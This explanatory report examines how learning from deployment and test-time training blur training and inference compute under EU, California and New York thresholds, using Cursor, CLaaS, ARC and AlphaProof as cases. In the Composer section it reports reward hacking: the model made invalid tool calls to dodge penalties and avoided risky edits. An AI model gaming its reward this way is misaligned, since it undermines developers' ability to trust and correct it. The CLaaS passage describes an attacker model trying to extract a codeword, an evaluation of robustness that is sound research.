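# Dividing Training from Inference Compute When AI Models Learn from Deployment

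## Training, inference and the legal thresholds that count only training

Training builds an AI model, and inference runs it to answer questions, write code or do other work for users. Laws in the European Union, California and New York identify the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them, and set no threshold for inference. This was workable while training and inference happened at different times and on different machines. But some developers now repeatedly update a model with data from its use by real users, which is called learning from deployment. The same computation can then serve a customer and help train the next version of the model. Whether and when a model crosses a legal threshold can depend on how much of that computation counts as training.

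### What a model computes

A large language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word. In a forward pass, the computer carries the tokens through the model layer by layer, multiplying by the weights and adding up the results, to produce a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass to get the next, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes, plus the work of processing the user's prompt.

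Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. In a forward pass, each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for a given token, and many current models use only some of their weights for each one. A model that has a trillion weights but uses 50 billion of them per token needs about 100 billion FLOP per token, not two trillion.

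Training adds a backward pass. The software first runs a forward pass on text whose next token it already has, and measures the error by comparing the model's probabilities with that token. It then works from the last layer back to the first, calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error. Each layer requires two rounds of multiplication, each about as large as the one in the forward pass. One gives the adjustment for that layer's weights, and the other carries the error back to the layer before. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N FLOP per token, and the two passes together take about 6N. Updating the weights afterwards adds little computation because it happens only once for a whole batch of tokens.

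Both figures are approximations that leave out most of the computation in attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. That computation grows with the length of the text, so the figures are too low for very long inputs.

For a whole training run on D tokens, the estimate is 6 × N × D. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, all of them active. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure in Meta's technical report. Running the model takes about 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token exchange takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. The training run used as much compute as about 47 billion such exchanges.

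### Why the two were easy to separate

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, divides the life of a model into development and deployment. In development, the company trains the model on a large, varied dataset (pre-training), then improves it with smaller, more specialised rounds of training (fine-tuning). Development takes a great deal of computation in a fairly short time, usually on one supercomputer. In deployment, copies of the finished model answer users, often on other machines, and the weights stay fixed. Separating the two kinds of computation by date or by location would therefore give much the same result.

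However much compute inference used, nobody had a reason to call it training, because it did not change the weights. A single request uses very little compute next to a training run, but according to the article, the requests to a widely used model can add up to several orders of magnitude more than training. By the 2N and 6N estimates, if N stays the same, inference overtakes training once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training, which for Llama 3.1 405B means about 47 trillion.

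Economists and forecasters also separate training compute from inference compute. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation from the research group Epoch AI, takes the scale of each as a separate input. An economy can use additional computing power to train larger AI models or to run more copies of existing ones, and GATE's users can study how best to divide it.

Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that rules based on training compute made sense when the most advanced models came from a few very long computations run by a few large laboratories. He compares the EU's threshold with a since-revoked American executive order and a non-statutory British code of practice, and finds that none of them imposes any obligation on inference.

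Even then, it was somewhat unclear what belonged in the training total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, not earlier test runs or later fine-tuning. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as a new model after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU has its own counting rules, which add up compute cumulatively and include some used beyond pre-training. These approaches differ on which parts of development to include, but all of them exclude the compute used to answer users.

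### The thresholds in December 2026

Lawmakers chose training compute partly because a developer can estimate it before releasing a model, and even before training it, as *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) explains. Training compute also correlates with a model's capabilities, and through them with the harm it might cause.

| Rule | Training compute above | What follows | Status on 5 December 2026 |
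|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, if the model also generates language, or images or video from text | The Commission regards the model as general-purpose | Current, though not legally binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | The Act presumes high-impact capabilities, the basis for "systemic risk" duties | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 operations | The model is a "frontier model" | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
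| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | The model is a "frontier model" | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The lowest figure, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes them as its own reading of the AI Act, which will guide its enforcement but is not legally binding. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, training a model of one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly this much compute. The formula above gives the same figure for a very large dataset of about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold falls within the range for eight rather small reference models that the Commission's experts examined, which had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters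 and took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Heim draws attention to the word "presumed", which means compute is not the only test. A provider whose model falls into the systemic-risk class must notify the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, and assess and reduce the risks the model poses. The training compute for Llama 3.1 405B was almost four times the threshold.

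These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or fine providers until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. It put additional questions to those whose models carry systemic risk, so a provider's position relative to the threshold already affects what the regulator asks.

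The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which lets it amend certain parts of a law without a full new legislative procedure. In an internal note from February 2026, the Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) that the Commission had lowered the priority of the criteria for designating systemic-risk models in the same note. Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months, and that the Commission had still not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. There is no sign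 that it had adopted an update by early December, so the original figure stands.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The changes listed in *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, include later deadlines for high-risk AI systems and a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. None of these changes affects the compute thresholds. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another, whereas the Commission's own page is dated 18 July 2025. The discrepancy may reflect a reissue or a mistake, but both sources give the same 10^23 criterion. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies to write formal technical standards for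 general-purpose models.

In the United States, the threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above it. President Trump revoked that order, but state law still uses the number. California's act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it was the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from developers of frontier models.

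New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk describes the amended law's compute threshold as identical to California's. Both laws count compute from the original training run and any later training or fine-tuning of the model, so the total can keep growing after the first version is finished. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the definition of a "large frontier developer", the category with the heaviest duties, now depends on annual revenue above $500 million instead of on compute. Training compute still determines which models the law covers.

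Federal policy could still displace both state laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot overturn a state statute by itself; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. The administration has also pressed for comprehensive federal legislation, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes New York's law as in tension with that effort. Both state laws still appeared to stand in early December 2026.

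### One computation with two uses

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a function, and the assistant runs on a model with 100 billion active parameters. The model processes 9,000 tokens of existing code and instructions and writes 1,000 tokens in reply. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, this takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. The programmer reads the suggestion and either keeps the code or deletes it, and the software records the choice.

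Some hours later the developer puts the same 10,000 tokens through a training step, using the programmer's choice as a reward. The step makes the model more likely to produce answers like those users kept and less likely to produce answers like those they deleted. At 6N FLOP per token, training on these tokens takes about 6 × 10^15 FLOP. The developer then releases the updated model, which handles the next request. The company behind the code editor Cursor uses this general kind of loop.

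The developer used 6 × 10^15 FLOP to calculate a change to the weights, which is training in the usual sense. The 2 × 10^15 FLOP used to generate the answer are harder to classify. The developer would have used them anyway, because a customer was waiting, but without them the programmer would have had no answer to judge and the developer would have had nothing to train on. If the developer had generated the same answer in its own data centre purely as training data, it would be natural to count that compute as part of making the next model.

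The difference is negligible for one request. With 100 million such requests a day, generating the answers alone takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP daily. If all the answers fed into later versions and the compute used to generate them counted as training, they would add 10^25 FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, in 50 days.

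## How models learn from their users' interactions

Cursor trains two of its models with a loop like the one in the programmer's example. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Composer is an agent that takes a request in ordinary language, then reads files, runs commands and edits code, sometimes over dozens of steps. Both learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that received high rewards. Developers usually do this before release, on practice tasks that a program or another model can grade. Cursor also does it after release, and bases the reward on what customers do with the output.

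### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor's Tab model came first. It runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that it handled more than 400 million requests a day. For each request, the model either shows a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key, or shows nothing. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had used a separate small model to score each suggestion on 11 features, and skipped any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changed the weights of Tab itself so that it would learn when to hold back a suggestion.

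In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is therefore worth 0.15, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15. A model that maximizes this reward will show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

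To turn rewards into changes to the weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. A "policy" here is just the model, seen as a rule for choosing actions. The method rests on this equation:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a) ]

- θ stands for the model's weights, and J(θ) for the average reward the model earns with them.
- ∇J(θ) is the gradient. It gives, for every weight, how much the average reward would change if that weight rose slightly, which is what the trainer needs to know.
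- s is the state, meaning the code the user is working on, and a is the action, meaning the suggestion the model made or its choice to make none.
- π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in state s. The gradient of its logarithm gives the direction in which to move each weight to make that action more likely.
- R(s, a) is the reward. A positive reward moves the weights towards the action, a negative one moves them away, and a larger reward moves them further.
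- E means the average over the states users bring and the actions the model takes in them.

The served pass, the forward pass that Cursor runs to answer the user, produces the action. The user's response determines the reward. The trainer then computes the gradient of log π by running the same tokens through the model again, forwards and then backwards. A suggestion's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and a single forward pass over the finished text gives all of them.

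The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

### Why the data must come from the current model

The average in the equation covers actions taken by the model with its current weights. Data that meets this condition is called on-policy, meaning that it was produced by the same version of the model that is being trained on it. After a single update, the stored suggestions are no longer on-policy because they come from the previous version. To get new ones, Cursor has to give users the new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, and see how they respond. Jackson and colleagues report that releasing a checkpoint of Tab and collecting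 the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million arrive in that time, but Jackson and colleagues do not give the share that Cursor trains on.

Suppose a model makes a certain kind of bad suggestion in 10% of cases, and an update cuts this to 1%. Data collected before the update contains the bad suggestion ten times as often as the new model would make it. A second update on that data would mostly target a fault that is now rare, and the data would contain little about whatever the new model does instead. The trainer can correct for this by weighting each example by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, which is 0.1 for the bad suggestions. But the further apart the two versions are, the more the result depends on a few examples with very large ratios, and the less reliable the update becomes.

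On-policy training therefore ties the update closely to the served pass. A developer can train any model on a book at any time, but on-policy training needs the output of one particular checkpoint and the reaction of a person who was trying to get something done with it. Cursor could generate similar output in its own data centre, but no user would be there to accept or reject it.

### Five hours with Composer

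Cursor trains its Composer model extensively before any customer uses it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the company took an open-weight model from another developer, trained it further on code, and applied reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. These sessions copy the user's computer closely, but the user is much harder to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) gives this as the reason for continuing to train Composer on real sessions, a method it calls real-time RL.

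A cycle begins when Cursor releases a checkpoint to users. As people work with it, software in the editor records how they respond. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards. It has not published the full reward, but part of it depends on the edits the model makes. The trainer then updates all of the model's weights. Before releasing the new checkpoint, Cursor tests it to check that nothing has become significantly worse. One of the tests is CursorBench, a collection of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the next cycle begins. Each cycle takes about five hours, so customers may use four or five versions of the model in a day.

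Cursor needs so many tokens because the reward is a very noisy guide to quality. A user may delete good code after changing their mind, or keep bad code without noticing. In a simulation, the trainer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, as Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs models for Cursor, explained in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A customer, however, asks once and gets one answer. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, which avoids adding a second source of error, but it also leaves hardware idle. In the same interview, Federico Cassano, research lead for Composer 2, called the live loop fairly inefficient because the training GPUs (the chips that do the calculations) spend a long time waiting for new data.

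Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, giving some users the new version and others the old one. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the underlying rates or the number of update cycles, so the figures show that the loop improved the model but not how much each cycle contributed.

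The loop also produced reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way the developer did not intend. Composer issues tool calls to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward on hard tasks by making an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. Composer also started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

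The fix for broken tool calls also matters for how to count computation. Before the fix, the served passes behind those calls answered a user but contributed nothing directly to training. The same kind of pass then began to supply training data, even though the fix changed only a rule for filtering the data, not the pass itself.

Real-time RL is still a small part of how Composer learns. Cassano pointed out that it cannot create a good model from nothing, because people will not use a bad model or give feedback on it. The cycle also may not keep getting shorter. Most users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but as agents take on longer jobs, a person may check the result only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect that feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging finished work.

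### Training while the model is in use

Cursor has to wait for each batch of user responses before it can train. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype for "continual learning as a service" that avoids much of this waiting by reusing older data. Applications send messages to the system as they would to any chat model, and the underlying model keeps learning from the conversations. The prototype ran on two GPUs. One served Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters, and the other trained it.

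Each exchange and its reward go into a replay buffer, a store of recent examples. Once the buffer holds 32 examples, the trainer starts drawing random batches from it, calculates an update for each batch, and loads the new weights into the serving model. It trains only a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The trainer can use the same example in several updates, so some of its data is slightly out of date. To limit the harm, it applies the probability ratio described above, caps the effect of examples whose probability has changed a lot, and deletes each example after a set number of updates.

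The test measured whether a model would follow its rules under attack. The model received a set of instructions, such as never to reveal a codeword, and a second model had up to three attempts to make it break them. The attacker adapted using feedback from each attempt. A short program checked every answer against the rules. Without learning, Qwen3-8B followed the rules in 54.3% of scenarios against a single attempt, but only 27.2% against the three-attempt attacker. The researchers then ran the system on 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and repeated the experiment nine times for each training method.

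The best method, self-distillation, raised the success rate to 75.2%. In self-distillation, a slowly changing copy of the model sees the feedback on an answer, and the trainer moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy. The more conventional policy gradient methods PPO and REINFORCE++ reached 49.0% and 43.9%. Fallah and colleagues also tested a version with fixed weights, in which they put the feedback from earlier scenarios into the model's prompt. That version reached 24.1%, no better than the model with no feedback. It later lost 8.9 percentage points of its gains on earlier scenarios, compared with 4.2 for self-distillation.

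Reusing data made a large difference. REINFORCE++ ended at 31.2% when it discarded each example after one update. Keeping examples for up to 25 updates raised this to 43.9%, but at 50 updates training collapsed. Self-distillation was still improving at 50. How current the data must be therefore depends on the training method, and data from one served pass can be used for many updates.

Training added almost nothing to the elapsed time because it ran alongside the scenarios, with each training step taking 5 to 10 seconds and each scenario 30 to 60. Fallah and colleagues call the training compute "free" in this sense, though it occupied a second GPU. A system can therefore do a lot of training without its users noticing any delay. The experiment is weaker evidence about learning from people, since a model played the attacker and a program assigned the rewards.

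### Every computation in the loop

The table lists the computations this kind of loop can involve. N is the number of active parameters in the model that is learning, and the figures are the same rough estimates as before.

| Computation | FLOP per token | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Served pass | 2N | Users; also training, if the developer trains on the output |
| Converting users' responses into rewards | Very little | Training |
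| Grading model, if there is one | 2 × the grader's own active parameters | Training |
| Separate recomputation of token probabilities, if there is one | 2N | Training |
| Forward pass of the update | 2N | Training |
| Backward pass of the update | 4N, or about 2N with a LoRA adapter | Training |
| Evaluation of the new checkpoint | 2N | Training, by deciding whether to keep the update |

Only the served pass can benefit both users and training. The developer does everything else in the table to improve the model, and a customer who has already received an answer gets nothing more from it. The served pass contributes to training only when its output reaches the trainer, so if a developer trains on one answer in ten, the other nine are ordinary inference.

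For a model with 32 billion active parameters, the size of Composer 2, serving a billion tokens takes about 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP, and training on them takes about 1.9 × 10^20. Cassano gave the same ratio when he told Sequoia Capital that training is effectively three forward passes. He thinks developers who report using far more compute to generate answers than to train on them are mostly using inefficient software. He was talking about simulated training, where the trainer can use every answer. In a live product, serving can take far more compute than training because it includes answers that nobody trains on.

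The computation needed to obtain a reward varies widely. Recording that a user pressed a key or deleted some code takes almost none. Some developers use another model as the judge, which can take more compute than the update. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a version of Tab's loop rebuilt with open software. Its editor plug-in records a rejection if the user makes a different edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. The team did not have enough real users to test this, so it had DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, score each completion from 0 to 10. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. DeepSeek-V3.1 has about 37 billion active parameters, so each token it read took about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP, roughly eight times as much as training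 the small model on a token.

Recomputing the token probabilities can add a forward pass to training. The serving software already calculates a probability for each token it picks, but the trainer can't just reuse these numbers. By the time a session arrives, the trainer may have a newer version of the weights. Even with identical weights, the two systems add up numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Cassano explained that Cursor's trainer reruns the forward pass for this reason on simulated sessions, but Cursor has not said whether the live loop works the same way. In the simplest arrangement, the update's own forward pass recomputes the probabilities, which adds no compute. Other trainers run a separate pass to record the probabilities before any weights change, which raises the trainer's total from 6N to 8N per token.

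A LoRA adapter reduces the compute needed for the backward pass. The error still has to be propagated back through every layer, but because the original weights are frozen, training can skip most of the weight-gradient calculations. The update then takes about 4N FLOPs per token instead of 6N.

Evaluation determines which weight changes are kept, although it does not calculate them. If a checkpoint fails its tests, Cursor does not release it, and the computation behind that update has no effect on the model customers use. The tests can require substantial computation because each CursorBench task takes a full agent session. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks.

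A computation's purpose is also not clear from the hardware it runs on. While training Composer 2, Cursor used GPUs that served Composer 1.5 to customers to generate simulated sessions for the new model at quiet times. The same chip could run a pass for a customer in the afternoon and a pass purely for training at night. To report the two separately, a developer would have to record the purpose of each job, because a list of machines would not distinguish them.

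### Slower retraining and learning without new weights

A developer can also store conversations for months and train its next named model on a selection of them. This is periodic retraining, which changes the weights less often than learning from deployment does and uses data less directly related to them. Older versions will have produced most of the conversations, so the data is off-policy, and the served passes may have happened long before the update. Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most providers trained on fixed datasets or on the work of paid labellers, and released a new model only every few months.

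One company can use both approaches. In May 2026, Cursor presented Composer 2.5 as a new version, trained with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. *Introducing Composer 2.5* traces both versions to the same open-weight checkpoint and does not mention real-time RL. If training began again from that checkpoint, what Composer 2 had learned from its users would not have carried over directly. A running total of the compute used under one product name could then include compute that did not affect the current weights.

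Many systems adapt to their users without changing any weights. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates learning stored in a model's weights from learning stored in the software around it, such as saved memories, reusable skills and rules for how to act. A chatbot with a memory feature might save a note that a user is vegetarian and add it to the prompt of later conversations. The next answer improves, and generating it takes slightly more compute because the prompt is longer, but the system runs no backward pass and creates no new checkpoint. The fixed-weight comparison in the CLaaS experiment worked similarly. It kept feedback in a prompt of up to 20,000 tokens and dropped the oldest feedback first. Test-time training is a different technique that changes some of the weights during a single task.

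Companies often describe all of these by saying that a product "learns" or "improves itself", so readers can't reliably tell from an announcement's wording whether any training took place. OpenAI's *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* describes an agent for accountants that improves through feedback from real use. OpenAI presents this as a faster version of work that engineers used to do by hand, such as examining unusual cases and adjusting prompts. An agent can improve in that way without any change to the underlying model.

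Elon Musk said in February 2026 that Grok 4.2 would improve every week based on real-world use and feedback, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a shop's blog that relayed his announcement. This sounds closer to Cursor's loop, but the weekly improvements could come from new weights, new prompts or other software changes, and the announcement does not specify which. Musk's AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, had already used live traffic in November 2025 to evaluate a model, which does not require training on the served passes. It quietly gave some users Grok 4.1 for two weeks and found that people preferred it to the previous model 64.78% of the time, as LexisNexis reported.

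Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its acquisition of the company, and said it would gain access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs. SpaceXAI had already trained Grok 4.5, released in July, with Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The two were also training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute. None of these announcements mentions real-time RL for Grok or for the larger model. Both the served passes and the updates would take more compute per token on a model with more active parameters, so a similar volume of user data would add computation much faster than it does for Composer.

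## How models train on the task in front of them

Unlike Cursor's loop, test-time training needs no reactions from users, because the software makes the training data out of the input itself. ("Test time" is the machine-learning term for the moment when a trained model meets new input.) A typical run has five steps:

1. An input arrives, such as a photograph, a puzzle or a long document.
2. The software builds a small training problem from it, one whose answers it can check.
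3. A few training steps change some of the model's weights.
4. The model produces its answer with the changed weights.
5. The software discards the changes, or keeps them for later inputs.

### Learning from a rotated photograph

The name "test-time training" comes from *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which aimed to help image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures unlike the ones they had trained on. A new photograph arrives without a label, so a classifier can't learn from it directly. But software can rotate the photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the rotation, which serves as the label. The network has one branch that predicts the object and another that predicts the rotation, and both use the same early layers. Training on rotation updates those shared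 layers, and the object branch then uses them to classify the photograph.

In the standard method, the software took ten gradient steps on each photograph, classified it, and then restored the original weights. This cut the error rate on a set of 2,000 images from 17.4% to 15.9%. A little under half of the gain came from including the rotation task in ordinary training, which lowered the error rate to 16.7% even with fixed weights. The method depends on the invented task having no easy shortcut. In one test, it did not improve results for pictures of airplanes, where black margins on many of the images revealed the rotation.

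An online version took a single gradient step per image and kept the changed weights for the next one. Its accuracy on badly corrupted images was still rising after 50,000 of them, even though none of them were labeled. Sun and colleagues ended by inviting researchers to abandon "the artificial division between training and testing altogether".

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of training a model on the task in front of it to a statistical method of the 1970s, which found the stored examples most similar to each new case and fitted a model to them before predicting. After 2019 the idea spread from images to robot control, language and video, according to *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

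### A temporary adapter for one puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven worked examples of a hidden rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. For a long time, language models did badly on these puzzles because each puzzle uses a new rule.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) turns a puzzle's worked examples into training data. If a puzzle has four examples, the software hides each in turn and asks the model to work it out from the other three. It makes more exercises by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids, up to 250 per puzzle. It then trains a LoRA adapter on these exercises, has the model solve several transformed versions of the real question, and takes a vote among the answers.

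A one-billion-parameter model solved 5% of 80 puzzles when it had the worked examples only in its prompt, and 29% when it had an adapter for each puzzle. An eight-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% on the full public validation set. The method stayed competitive on a harder version of the benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry, which scored 24.03%, built on an earlier system that used test-time training.

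Training on each puzzle takes little compute. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes a similar system that spent 12 or 51 seconds adapting to each puzzle, depending on the model, on a single consumer graphics card. Preparing the two models had taken 15 and 98 hours respectively on one H100, a much faster data-centre chip. The shorter preparation run took as long as adapting to 4,500 puzzles.

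Training for each puzzle started from the same prepared model, so a run through 400 puzzles would produce 400 separate adapters. It is ambiguous whether the developer updated the model's parameters, because the weights in use changed for each puzzle, but no version of the model contained the changes from more than one puzzle. In a commercial product, an adapter like this would alter the model for one user during one request, while everyone else kept using the original.

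The developer also could not simply have merged the adapters. Akyürek and colleagues trained one shared adapter on all the ARC puzzles, and it solved seven fewer of the 80 than separate adapters did. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, a shared adapter did better than separate ones. How much test-time training can improve a single shared model therefore depends partly on how much the tasks have in common.

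### Days of practice on one problem

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a three-billion-parameter network suggests the next proof step while a search program explores the possibilities. The network learned mainly by attempting about 80 million problems, which took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day).

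When the trained system can't solve a problem, it can practise on variants of it. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of these, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of the network tries to prove or disprove them, Lean checks its attempts, and the copy trains only on the proofs that pass. Practice stops once the copy has proved the original statement. The reinforcement learning algorithm is the one that trained the main network, and it descends from the method DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used to learn Go by playing against itself.

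| Average compute per problem | Method | Historical Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search with fixed weights | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search with fixed weights | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Test-time reinforcement learning | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Test-time reinforcement learning | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates, and the Olympiad set leaves out geometry. Practicing for 500 TPU-days uses a thousand times as much compute as searching for 12 TPU-hours. At 500 TPU-days each, 160 problems would use as much compute as the whole main reinforcement learning stage.

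Hubert and colleagues present the 500 TPU-days as an inference budget that excludes the main training run, but they call the same computation training when they describe how it works. Both descriptions are accurate, because the system answers a question by running a training algorithm.

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to open research and engineering problems with a much smaller budget. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a LoRA adapter for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model works on a single problem for 50 rounds. In each round it makes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and one gradient step updates the adapter. The software stores earlier solutions so that later attempts can start from good ones. The training objective favours the very best attempts, because one excellent solution is enough, whereas ordinary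 reinforcement learning rewards a high average.

The method lowered the best known upper bound on a constant in a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also produced a program for one AI operation that ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. It fell short of the record on another inequality and did not beat the top human programs in a second competition.

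A run costs about $500. Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume 3,000 prompt tokens and 16,000 generated tokens per attempt, or 486 million tokens over 25,600 attempts. The model uses about 5.1 billion parameters per token, so generating the attempts takes roughly 5 × 10^18 FLOP and training the adapter on them takes another 10^19. The total is 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP, so more than 600,000 such runs would be needed to reach the EU's 10^25 threshold.

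To test how much of the success came from changing the weights, the researchers drew 25,600 attempts from the model with fixed weights and kept the best. The resulting program took 5,390 microseconds, more than four times as long as the trained model's. On the Erdős problem, the fixed model reached 0.380906, which also beat the earlier record. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) objects that this comparison did not match the compute. The two methods made the same number of attempts, but by the estimate above, TTT-Discover used about three times as much computation, enough for some 77,000 attempts without training. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* also found that one or two training steps worked best on its own programming tasks, where most attempts earned an informative score, and that more steps made results worse. Long training may help mainly where useful rewards are rare.

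TTT-Discover changes the model's weights through ordinary reinforcement learning, so the phrase "updates the model's parameters" is accurate. But the phrase leaves out the purpose, which is to find a proof or a fast program. Either can be used without the model that found it, so the researchers have no reason to use the adapter again.

### Layers that learn while they read

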